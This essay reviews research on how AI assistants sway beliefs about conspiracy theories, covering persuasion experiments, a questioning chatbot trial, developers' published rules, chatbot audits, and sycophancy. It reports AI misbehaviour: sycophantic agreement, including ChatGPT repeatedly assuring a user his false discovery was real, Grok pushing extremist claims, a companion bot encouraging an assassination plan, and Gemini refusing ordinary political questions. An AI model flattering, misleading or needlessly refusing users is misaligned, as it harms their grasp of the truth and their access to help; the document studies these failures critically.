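Some participants could also check the answer. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State University report, describes three options: a small warning icon, a button that people had to press to continue, and a button they could ignore. Only people who pressed a button trusted the assistant less. Nearly half of those who could ignore the button pressed it, though they may have been more doubtful to begin with.

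### Reasonable trust or gullibility

One reading of these results is that people responded sensibly to testimony from a usually reliable source. Most of what assistants tell people is true, so an assistant's confident support for a theory is some evidence for it. The other reading is that people cannot tell true claims from false ones while they are talking to an AI, and are persuaded by whatever sounds well informed. Costello and colleagues lean towards the second reading, describing the way AI persuades as "truth-blind from the receiver's side".

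The average change is quite consistent with a reasonable level of trust. Suppose a user thinks there is a 36 percent chance that the AI is giving its honest assessment, and that such an assessment would be right nine times in ten. Otherwise, the user assumes, the AI's choice of side is no more informative than a coin toss. If the AI argues for the theory, Bayes' rule takes this user from 55 percent to 69, close to the average rise in the first experiment. A user who started at the same point but put the chance of honesty at 72 percent should go to 82. The average participant behaved as if they were fairly suspicious, as they should have been, since the consent form had warned that some information might be inaccurate.

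As in the debunking trials, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, here in whichever direction the AI argued. Frequent AI users changed their beliefs less, possibly because they had seen AI make mistakes.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that sound reasoning can go wrong in such a setting. In its mathematical model, a Bayesian reasoner who receives only evidence chosen to fit what they already suspect becomes more and more certain without getting any closer to the truth. In an experiment in which people had to discover a hidden rule, an ordinary chatbot had much the same effect.

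But reasonable trust should also fall when a source does badly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does. Participants answered 30 questions with definite right answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. The AI was right in all of the first four conversations for some participants and wrong in all four for others. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the participant.

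When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they took the AI's record into account. In one experiment, the AI ended by arguing for the wrong answer to a question the participant had answered correctly and very confidently. It persuaded participants 67 percent of the time if it had been right before and 21 percent if it had been wrong. Without this feedback, the AI that had always been wrong succeeded 48 percent of the time and the one that had always been right 38 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment that used questions people were unsure about, the corresponding rates without feedback were 89 and 90 percent.

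The experiment's design makes this failure more excusable than it looks. In the first four conversations, both the reliable and the unreliable AI agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, so participants could tell them apart only by the quality of the AI's arguments, not by comparing its answers with their own.

Participants picked up on that clue to some extent. In the experiment with the 89 and 90 percent figures, the unreliable AI persuaded participants 53 percent of the time when it disagreed with them in the first four conversations, compared with 83 percent for the reliable AI. Participants also guessed afterwards that the unreliable AI had been wrong more often. Yet on the last question they followed it as readily as the reliable one. This is hard to defend as reasonable trust, because someone who has noticed several bad arguments from a source has reason to be more careful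 with the next one.

The AI changed 42 percent of people's minds in conversation but only 17 percent when it stated an answer without any argument, so people were not simply obeying it. They wanted an explanation but often could not tell whether it was sound.

How well people could tell true arguments from false ones depended on how sure they were of their own answer. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the AI's record could not have revealed the right answer. Among people who were about 50 percent sure, true arguments did about 1 percentage point better than false ones. Among people who were 90 percent sure, true arguments did 17 points better. Most of this gap came from people who were confidently right and resisted false arguments. Being confident in a wrong answer did much less to make people resist true arguments.

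This may explain why arguing for the truth had no advantage on average in the experiments on conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure, and such people have little knowledge to test an argument against. Someone who is confident that the moon landings happened, and knows the evidence, would probably be harder to mislead. But few people are emotionally attached to their answer to a physics puzzle, so the comparison with conspiracy beliefs is only suggestive.

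A false position can also be hard for the AI to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as it is on day 10. GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5 with some participants, but it gave up this position in 54 percent of those conversations because the answer is plainly day 9. GPT-5, tested on a set of questions that left this one out, never gave up its assigned position in 702 conversations. Users may not be able to rely on a misleading AI to contradict itself.

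Neither reading explains all of these results. Giving an assistant some initial trust is reasonable, and the average shift in belief was not reckless. But people are poor judges of arguments on subjects they know little about, and they don't trust an assistant less after it makes bad arguments. This is compatible with the reasoner view, since Levy never claimed that people can check evidence for themselves. However, it weakens any claim that a fall in belief after a conversation shows that someone weighed the evidence and found it good.

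### Who is responsible for accuracy

If the user's trust was reasonable, the user is no more to blame than Levy's tourist with the altered map. The person who told the AI to promote the theory and the company whose model followed that instruction are responsible, because they made a normally reliable source unreliable. The user still has a duty to respond to warning signs, and the company should make those signs visible, for example by linking to sources and showing how often the assistant is wrong.

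If even careful users cannot track the truth within a conversation, more of the responsibility for checking answers falls on the company. A notice that AI can make mistakes does not shift that responsibility to users. Jones and colleagues told participants that the advisor might be wrong and that they should think critically, but many still followed an AI that had been wrong every time. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a warning icon alone did not lower trust. Someone has to check the answer before it reaches the user, or the user needs a way to check it outside the conversation.

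Some philosophers doubt that an AI's statements count as testimony. Petruzella (2026), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, observes that people already treat them as testimony on many subjects, by challenging them and citing them as sources. But *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model is trained on people's testimony but does not take responsibility for what it says the way a speaker does. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, conclude that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if at least one person accepts responsibility for them.

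An assistant's record of accuracy is less informative than a thermometer's. People reasonably trust thermometers because of their good record, even though a thermometer can't take responsibility for its readings. But a thermometer gives everyone the same reading, whereas an operator can give an assistant new instructions that users never see, so a model that was accurate yesterday may argue for a conspiracy theory today. A company that takes responsibility for its assistant's answers gives users another reason to trust them.

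Companies also can't assume that people will get better at checking with practice. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real. They did 21 percent better with an AI's help, but when they judged new items alone, they did 15 percent worse by the fourth week than at the start. The study was small, but it does not support the hope that talking to an accurate AI will prepare people for an inaccurate one.

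An honest assistant can at least avoid relying on the number of its claims to persuade people. Twenty-five claims in one conversation will change most people's views more than three will, but hardly anyone will check all twenty-five. A user who gets two or three points, with a source for each, can check in a few minutes whether the assistant was right.

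## Experiments in which an AI asks questions instead of arguing

An assistant that only asks questions makes no factual claims, so it can't mislead users with false ones. It also seems to treat them as reasoners, since any change of mind has to come from their own thinking. If people hold some false beliefs because they have never examined them, questions alone might weaken those beliefs.

### Street epistemology

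The philosopher Peter Boghossian introduced a questioning method called street epistemology in his book *A Manual for Creating Atheists*. The questioner asks how someone came to hold a belief and how reliable that way of forming beliefs is, but supplies no facts. Supporters describe the aim as exploring a belief rather than arguing against it, though the book's title refers to a specific result, making people atheists.

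An invented example shows how asking questions differs from arguing. Dana tells an assistant that she is 80 percent sure NASA faked the landings, because nobody has landed on the moon since 1972. An assistant that argues might reply that NASA's share of the federal budget fell from over 4 percent in 1966 to about 1 percent in 1975, and that NASA cancelled three planned landings. Dana says she had never heard of the cancelled landings and lowers her confidence to 65 percent.

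In the other invented conversation, the assistant asks where Dana got the idea. "A video my brother sent me," she says. The assistant asks how she would choose between that video and one that made the opposite case just as confidently. Dana admits that she doesn't know and lowers her confidence to 70 percent, but she still has no idea why the landings stopped.

Street epistemology relies partly on the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 experiment in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this illusion. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. They rated their understanding again after answering a test question about each and reading an expert's explanation.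 Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain something. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

Philip Fernbach and several colleagues thought that people might become less extreme about politics if they saw that they understood policies less well than they believed. In the 2013 experiments, people who had to explain how a policy would work became more moderate, but people who only listed their reasons for supporting it did not. *Too humble for words* gives cancelling student debt as an example of the policies that such studies ask about. The 2013 finding may not be reliable, because Crawford and Ruscio reported in 2021 that they had failed to replicate it in three preregistered studies.

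Even when people overestimate how well they understand something, discovering this is not always a reason to doubt a belief. Someone who can't explain how a toilet works should still expect it to flush. Most people who accept the moon landings couldn't explain how the astronauts got back into lunar orbit, but they don't need to, because their belief is based on testimony.

### A trial of a questioning chatbot

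Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, surveyed 2,036 Americans in April 2024. All of them rated seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10, including the theory that Taylor Swift's relationship with a football player was part of a plot to get Joe Biden re-elected. The researchers wanted people who believed a theory but had some doubts, so they picked one that each person had rated from 6 to 9, as close to 8 as possible. (The paper's methods section gives the upper limit as 10.)

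They then randomly assigned these believers to one of three tasks: writing down their reasons for the belief, writing down their reservations about it, or talking for about five minutes to a GPT-4 chatbot called Chip. A fourth group wrote down reservations about an ordinary belief concerning food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Everyone then rated the belief again.

Chip followed an eleven-step script. It asked whether the belief was important to the person, how they had come to hold it, what reservations they had, and how they would view evidence against it. Participants knew in advance that Chip would not state any facts or opinions.

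Average ratings fell significantly in all four groups. The regression results for 1,236 people imply a fall of very roughly half a point on the scale, or about 5 points out of 100. The table shows how much further belief in the conspiracy theories fell than belief in the statements about food.

| Task | Extra fall, on the 0–10 scale | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Listing reasons for the theory | 0.03 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
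| Listing reservations about the theory | 0.30 | −0.02 to 0.61 |
| Talking to the chatbot | 0.06 | −0.26 to 0.37 |

The chatbot did no better than a text box with written instructions. No difference between groups was significant, but the margins of error are wide compared with the total fall of half a point, so the trial could easily have missed a real advantage for one of the tasks.

A more serious weakness is that nobody rated a belief twice without reflecting on it in between. The beliefs were chosen for their high ratings, so the ratings would probably have fallen a little anyway. This probably explains only part of the fall, since belief fell by 1.4 points out of 100 after an unrelated chat in a later experiment by Costello and colleagues. But the effect could be larger here, because people may rate a statement from a list less consistently than a theory they have described themselves.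 The falls were also similar after very different tasks, as one would expect if the tasks did little.

Listing reasons probably changed participants' ratings very little. Costello and colleagues had some participants rate their theory before setting out their evidence for it, and others rate it afterwards. The average ratings were 82.5 and 80.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

Meyer and colleagues also measured how readily people suspect plots in general. In the most suspicious third, no task significantly changed people's beliefs, and some people may have become surer. Each group contained only about 100 people, so the study could have missed a small effect. Still, in the 2024 experiments, an AI that presented evidence did persuade people who accepted nearly every popular theory to lower their ratings.

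The researchers suggest that such people hold particular theories as part of a worldview. But the same people also tended to change their beliefs about food less, and a belief about spicy food is unlikely to be part of a conspiratorial worldview. They may just be firmer about whatever they agree with. Alternatively, someone who seldom suspects plots but rates their belief in one theory at 8 may have overstated it, which would make a lower rating more likely next time.

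People who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate did not significantly change it either. Meyer and colleagues suspect that these participants were really saying how confident they were in it.

### Doubt without better judgement

If questioning weakens ordinary beliefs as much as conspiracy theories, it makes people doubt without helping them tell true claims from false ones. If Dana had instead been 80 percent sure that the landings were real because a teacher told her so, she might also have lowered her confidence when asked how she would choose between that teacher and an equally confident one who disagreed.

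The trial is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. Only one comparison is like for like, between people who listed reservations about a theory and people who listed reservations about food. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 0.3 points more in the first group, which could be chance or could mean that it fell nearly twice as far. The claim about spicy food is also not an established truth, and Chip did not question anyone about whether the Earth is round.

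Reflection could favour the truth if people can think of better objections to false claims than to true ones, but they would need to have heard those objections already. Someone who has never heard of the cancelled moon landings won't think of them just because a chatbot asks what doubts they have.

General doubt can still make people more accurate on average if they are overconfident. A common score for confidence is the squared gap between it and the truth, where a true claim counts as 1, a false one counts as 0, and lower scores are better. A person who goes from 80 to 75 percent sure of a false claim improves their score from 0.64 to 0.56. If the claim is true, their score worsens from 0.04 to 0.06. The gain is more than three times the loss, so the average score improves if at least 23 of every 100 such beliefs are false.

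Conspiracy theories on a researcher's list would probably pass that test. But the improvement then comes from choosing mostly false beliefs to question, and somebody has to judge the evidence to make that choice. An assistant that questioned every belief equally would weaken many sound ones, much as some prebunking seems to make people suspicious of everything.

Meyer and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They warn that malicious users could weaken true beliefs with such a chatbot, at least for a while, and that well-meaning ones might be mistaken about what is true. Such misuse would also be hard to detect, because a fact-checker would find no false statements in the conversation.

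Proponents of the method argue that a chatbot that states no facts cannot invent any. This is an advantage, since AIs that persuade with large numbers of facts get many of them wrong. But such a chatbot also can't tell people anything they don't know.

They also argue that the method respects people's autonomy because it prompts reflection without trying to persuade. Yet they instructed Chip to "gently guide" people towards contradictions in their beliefs and to end by summarising where they had seemed willing to reconsider. They did not tell it to point out where someone's reasons were good. Chip's questions therefore encouraged doubt more than confidence, even though it never said that a theory was false.

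### What the chatbot failed to follow up

In two of the published conversations, the questions produced little reflection. In one, the participant believed that someone had murdered the financier Jeffrey Epstein to protect his associates. Chip asked what they would think if evidence emerged for the official account of his death. They replied that they would have to accept undeniable proof. Chip had no evidence to offer, so it moved on to its next question.

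The other participant thought the US Food and Drug Administration was hiding natural cures to please drug companies. Near the end of the conversation, they mentioned that a doctor had once given them a medicine that would have killed them if they had not sought a second opinion. That experience may well have been the main source of their distrust. Chip noted "a personal experience with healthcare", summarised the conversation and gave them the code word for finishing the survey.

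*Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?*, a paper on recommendation chatbots, argues that dialogue alone does not make people reflect, because they can answer questions out of habit. It proposes that chatbots ask more searching questions. In the second conversation, though, Chip mainly needed to take account of an answer it had already received.

### Persuasion without evidence

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that belief fell by 3.8 points out of 100 when the AI was not allowed to use evidence, compared with 10.9 points when it was. The 3.8-point fall is close to the fall of about 5 points after people talked to Chip. Neither experiment compared its chatbot conversations with conversations on an unrelated topic.

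The chatbot without evidence said that the theory was false, told stories and used analogies. In 91 percent of its opening messages, it acknowledged people's feelings or asked them to think about those affected, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. Chip didn't contradict anyone and asked people for their own doubts, which they may accept more readily than a stranger's. The results are too imprecise to show whether this approach made Chip more effective.

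The chatbot without evidence somewhat resembled deep canvassing, in which campaigners listen without judgment and exchange personal stories with people. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found in 2020 that such conversations can durably reduce prejudice. But stories and appeals to empathy were not associated with larger drops in conspiracy belief. An immigrant's story can be a good reason to think differently about immigrants, but the grief of a victim's family is not evidence of who planned an attack.

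An AI model rated how much the chatbots in *Just the Facts* used different strategies. Socratic questioning and rapport-building tended to occur together, and the group of strategies that included both had no detectable effect on how much belief fell. This is only indirect evidence about questioning, because few of the chatbots relied on questions.

### Socratic assistants that also supply facts

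Several writers have proposed assistants modelled on Socrates, mostly to help people with moral decisions. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* describes one called SocrAI, which would try to improve users' arguments without advising them on what is right. It might leave an inaccuracy uncorrected and follow a user's argument to its conclusion if that made the user think more precisely. It could ask someone who believes the moon landings were faked how many people would have had to keep the secret, and for how long.

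This sort of assistant doesn't have to withhold facts as Chip did. *Rage against the authority machines* lists the tasks of a Socratic adviser, starting with supplying empirical support and including clarifying vague concepts and pointing out inconsistencies. Such an adviser could tell Dana about the cancelled landings and still leave her to work out what they mean for her argument.

Recent trials do not show that questions can replace information. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people debated political issues with an AI. Those who defended their own opinion while the AI opposed it softened their position. Others had to play devil's advocate while the AI defended the opinion they actually held. They reported less ability to see the other side's perspective than people who did a task without AI, although the researchers had expected the exercise to make them more open-minded.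 Hearing a knowledgeable AI support their own opinion seems to have discouraged them from reconsidering it. The comparison with the task without AI is weaker than the comparison between the two kinds of debate, because that task also differed from the debates in other ways.

Results from teaching are more encouraging. In a 2026 study of a Socratic chatbot at Georgia Tech, students said they had to explain their reasoning and face their misconceptions, especially if they were fully engaged. These are students' own accounts, from a course in which the teachers knew the right answers. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) uses Socratic questions to teach people to recognise bad arguments. Users said which of two chatbots challenged their assumptions more, but their answers don't show whether they became better at judging claims.

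An assistant can also answer one question and leave another open. *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* tested a chatbot that ended its answers with hints about what else the user might want to know. Its users put more effort into forming an opinion and considered more perspectives than users of simpler chatbots.

Questions are probably most useful for learning which evidence a person needs. The successful debunking experiments also began by asking participants why they believed their theory. The person who distrusted the Food and Drug Administration had a frightening experience with one doctor's prescription. An assistant that asked about it could explain what the mistake implies about that doctor and why it isn't evidence that the government is hiding a cure for cancer.

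## How deployed assistants respond to false beliefs

The chatbots in these trials followed researchers' instructions, but the assistants most people use follow rules their developers wrote. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each published some of their rules.

### The developers' written rules

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, from May 2024, lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviours. The first Spec gave the example of a user who thinks the Earth is flat. The model was to mention the scientific consensus and, if the user insisted, reply that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it was not there to persuade them. This reply avoids treating the user as a target for correction, but it hardly treats them as a reasoner, because the model never asks why they think so and gives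 them very little to weigh.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, introduced a principle called "Seek the truth together", under which models should avoid steering users to serve an agenda but should give critical feedback where it is useful. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists other rules from that version, including rules against lying and against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in August 2026 the company clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "Why did NASA fake the moon landings?" contains such a premise.

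The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the rules around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI defines supporting agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Models should answer objectively by default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not guess from their messages what they would like to hear. For example, a user can ask for the best case that the Moon landings were a hoax, but the model should still answer objectively if a user merely sounds like a believer.

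Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can also ask for a particular perspective, and their users may never see that instruction. Developers could therefore steer users without their knowledge, which is also the objection to covert infiltration, though other rules limit such steering.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. The model may raise information the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will conclude as a decision they have already made. Even if an assistant correctly predicted that the moon-landing user would drop the theory after an hour's thought, it would still have to leave the thinking to the user. This is close to treating people as reasoners. However, Mowshowitz complains that many of the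 new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases.

Anthropic sets out its rules for Claude in a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version forbids Claude to influence people with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. As a test, it says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Claude should be reticent about its opinions on questions such as the ethics of abortion, where informed people disagree because of their values. Where the evidence is clear, as in Anthropic's example of the roundness of the Earth, Claude should say so plainly, even if this is unwelcome. Anthropic also wants Claude to be willing to disagree with experts. These rules treat people as reasoners both by restricting the means of persuasion and by leaving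 the conclusion open to evidence.

xAI, which makes Grok, began publishing Grok's instructions in May 2025. Grok had been telling people on the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. The published text told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. In July 2025 xAI added that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler in public posts, and xAI removed the line.

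Those 2025 instructions mostly concern which sources Grok should believe and contain little about how to treat the person asking. Scepticism towards official sources is different from openness to evidence. A model that discounts all mainstream reporting will reject some false reports and many true ones, as people do after training that only makes them more suspicious.

Written rules do not guarantee behaviour, so someone has to test an assistant to find out how it answers a person with a false belief. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) found significant gaps between what developers promise and what their models do.

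### An audit of seven chatbots

In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories between October and December 2024. They wrote their questions in the voice of someone "casually curious", such as a person who had just seen a meme or heard a politician repeat a rumour. Five of the theories were old, including those about the September 11 attacks and the killing of John F. Kennedy. The other four concerned recent events, and some were only days or weeks old. One was that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton, which struck Florida that October.

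The researchers asked 5 to 15 questions about each theory. Some were neutral ("Who killed JFK?") and some were worded as if the theory were true ("Why did the CIA kill JFK?"). The researchers then checked each answer for ten features, such as facts against the theory, references to reliable sources, and presentation of the theory as an equal alternative to the official account.

Most answers described the theory, called it a conspiracy theory and gave facts against it. The chatbots differed in what else they did.

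| Chatbot | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Gave facts and reliable sources more consistently than any other |
| Microsoft Copilot | Often gave facts but seldom pointed to sources |
| ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo | Often pointed to sources but gave fewer facts |
| ChatGPT 4 Mini | Usually gave facts but left open who killed Kennedy |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Often declined to answer, especially about politics |
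| Grok-2 Mini | Gave facts and sources but also lent the theories some credence |
| Grok-2 Mini "Fun Mode" | Joked, took no position and recommended conspiracist websites |

Gemini answered 36 questions with one of three stock refusals. When asked whether Trump had rigged the 2024 election, Grok's Fun Mode compared the truth to dark matter and said nothing further. Gemini's response is close to declining and Grok's is close to playing along, which are two of the five ways an assistant could reply to someone who says the moon landing was a hoax. The researchers had no category for answers that asked the user a question, so the audit doesn't show whether any chatbot tried to find out why the user was asking.

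Responses also varied by theory. Chatbots were firm about September 11, Barack Obama's birthplace, Hurricane Milton and "chemtrails", the idea that aircraft secretly spray harmful substances. They were less thorough about two theories involving Trump. They disapproved most explicitly of the Great Replacement theory and the rumour that Haitian immigrants were eating people's pets, but referred to fewer sources. Every chatbot tended to entertain several possibilities about Kennedy.

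FitzGerald and colleagues infer that companies build their safeguards selectively and worry most about looking racist. That may be right, but they could see only the assistants' answers, and a difference in the training material would produce the same pattern. The finding about disapproval is also shaky, because the people coding the answers agreed least about it.

Their treatment of the Kennedy theories is harder to accept. They count them among the "comprehensively debunked" theories and treat the chatbots' tentative answers as a weakness, yet they also mention many open questions about the assassination. They criticise one chatbot's answer that, correctly, described many theories about the killing as having been proposed, including one about the CIA. In 1979 a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that Kennedy was probably the victim of a conspiracy, although other experts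 later rejected the sound recording it relied on. An assistant can say that the evidence points to Lee Harvey Oswald and still mention this history.

The researchers suggest that chatbots should learn to recognise conspiracist styles of questioning, whatever the topic, and answer with "firmly anti-conspiracist messaging". That would apply generalism at a very large scale, and early questions about Watergate would have triggered the same messaging. FitzGerald and colleagues also warn that an assistant that bluntly shuts down a line of questioning may send the user to a more agreeable source.

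Chatbots gave facts against the theory in answer to 78 percent of the leading questions and 73 percent of the neutral ones. This is mildly reassuring, since they were at least no more inclined to agree with someone who already seemed to believe. But the researchers never replied to the chatbots' first answers, and a real believer would often argue back.

### Later audits

Those seven chatbots are now old. In August 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten chatbots on ten false claims then in the news. It put each claim to each chatbot as an innocent question, as a leading question, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 35 percent of their answers, up from 18 percent a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero. Much of the increase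 may therefore have come from chatbots that used to refuse but now answered by searching the web, sometimes using bad sources.

Perplexity, the most reliable chatbot in the earlier audit, repeated 47 percent of the false claims, and Claude, which FitzGerald and colleagues did not test, repeated 10 percent. With only 30 questions per chatbot, either score could easily be off by ten points. A third of the questions came from a would-be propagandist, so those answers are weak evidence of how chatbots respond to ordinary users. NewsGuard also sells data to AI companies, so it benefits if their chatbots look unreliable. Still, the two audits together suggest that a chatbot's good record on well-known theories is a poor guide to how it handles new rumours, since a search for a two-day-old rumour may find only its supporters' pages.

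These models are also more than a year old. Among newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories even when researchers told it to, while competing models mostly complied.

### Fact-checks in public

On X, people can ask an assistant a question by tagging its account under someone else's post, and everyone who reads the thread sees the answer. Renault, Mosleh and Rand studied about 1.67 million English-language requests of this kind to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025 in *@Grok Is This True?*. Fact-checking requests made up 7.6 percent of all direct interactions with the two accounts.

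When Grok and Perplexity judged the same post, they agreed 53 percent of the time. In 14 percent of cases, one called the claim true and the other called it false. On 100 posts that professional fact-checkers also rated, Grok's ratings matched theirs 55 percent of the time and Perplexity's 58 percent.

The professional fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64 percent of the time, so those figures are less poor than they look. Many posts on X are exaggerated or missing context, and careful people can disagree over whether to call them false or misleading. The assistants did somewhat worse than a human colleague would have on a task without a clear right answer. Versions of Grok that the researchers queried directly, instead of through the account on X, agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. The weakness may therefore be partly due to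 how xAI set up the public account.

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading a fact-check from Grok or Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew the fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Grok's owner is a prominent political figure, so readers were probably using what they knew about the source, as Levy says people generally do. They may not have used it well, because an owner's politics is weak evidence about whether a particular answer is accurate.

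A public fact-check also serves a different purpose from a private conversation. The person who tags Grok may already have made up their mind and want to embarrass the post's writer. Grok then tells the writer, in front of an audience, that they are wrong. This is a poor setting for changing the writer's mind, although onlookers may benefit.

### Assistants that agree too much

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised almost anything users told it, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, was that it had begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which weakened another part of the training that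 had been keeping sycophancy in check. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Sycophancy persisted after that update. In 2026 Anthropic examined conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes its finding that Claude was sycophantic in 38 percent of those about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships, the two worst subjects. On both, the assistant usually has only the user's account and little evidence to check it against.

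*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics such as gun control with chatbots that agreed with them or challenged them. A brief conversation with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while one with a disagreeable chatbot made them less extreme and less certain. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it unbiased, but judged the disagreeable one to be highly biased.

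The researchers then separated two things that sycophantic chatbots do: choosing facts that favour the user's side and praising the user. The one-sided facts made people more certain, and the praise made the conversation enjoyable. A company could therefore train its assistant to stop flattering people and receive fewer complaints about sycophancy, while the assistant's choice of facts still made users overconfident. This is the same danger as misleading people with true statements, except that here the users' own opinions determine which facts they hear.

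Cheng and colleagues found similar effects in personal quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), they gave 11 models posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The forum had judged the writers of these posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them about half the time. In two further experiments with 1,604 people, participants who got a sycophantic answer became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Personal quarrels are very different from conspiracy theories, but users' preference for sycophantic models gives companies a commercial reason not to fix the problem.

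Someone who becomes more certain after an assistant agrees with them may be reasoning correctly. Suppose a user is 60 percent sure of a claim and thinks the assistant agrees with nine in ten true claims and two in ten false ones. By Bayes' rule, its agreement should raise their confidence to 87 percent. If it actually agrees with eight in ten false claims, the right figure is 63 percent. The user has applied the rule correctly but underestimated how often the assistant agrees with false claims. They have little chance to discover this from their own conversations, because they seldom see the assistant agree with someone who holds the opposite view.

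### False beliefs built by two

Sycophancy does the most harm in conversations that last for weeks. In *Hallucinating with AI* (2026), the philosopher Lucy Osler argues that people and chatbots can build a false belief together. Osler starts from the theory of distributed cognition, according to which thinking can take place partly in the tools a person uses. For example, someone with a poor memory who writes everything in a notebook relies on it the way other people rely on their memory, so a mistake in the notebook becomes a mistake in what the person remembers.

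A chatbot can introduce errors in the same way. It can also take up an error that began with the user and develop it, which a notebook cannot do. Osler thinks the second case is more worrying, because a chatbot is both a tool for thinking and something that seems like another person. People normally test a strange idea by telling someone and seeing how they react. If a chatbot goes along with the idea, the idea seems to have passed that test, so the belief begins to feel like a shared fact.

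Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Chail had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot on the app Replika. The chatbot encouraged his plan, and when he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. But he seems to have begun the plan before he signed up, since he had applied months earlier for jobs that might have brought him near the royal family.

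The case of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter, fits Osler's account better. According to a New York Times investigation in August 2025, Brooks began by asking ChatGPT about the number pi. Over three weeks and some 300 hours of conversation, ChatGPT convinced him that they had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. Brooks had no history of mental illness. He asked more than 50 times whether any of it was real, and ChatGPT assured him each time that it was. He finally described the discovery to Gemini, which told him there was almost no chance that it was true.

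Brooks kept asking the right question, so he seems more like Levy's tourist with the altered map than like someone protecting a comforting belief. He presumably also enjoyed believing he was a genius, so the two explanations could both be partly true. One independent opinion was more useful to him than 50 checks with the same source. An assistant that detects it has been encouraging a surprising idea for days could suggest getting an independent opinion.

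Clinicians have begun to publish cases too. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman in California who came to believe that her dead brother had left a digital version of himself for her to find. She had not slept for a day and a half and was using ChatGPT, which at first said it could not bring him back but later told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging. She spent time in a psychiatric hospital and recovered with antipsychotic medication. The delusions returned three months later, after another period of poor sleep.

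She was also taking a prescribed stimulant. Stimulants and lack of sleep can each bring on psychosis, a state in which people lose touch with reality, so nobody can tell from her case whether she would have become ill without the chatbot. Early psychosis may also lead people to talk to chatbots for hours. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to follow many people over time and compare those who used chatbots heavily before any symptoms began with similar people who did not.

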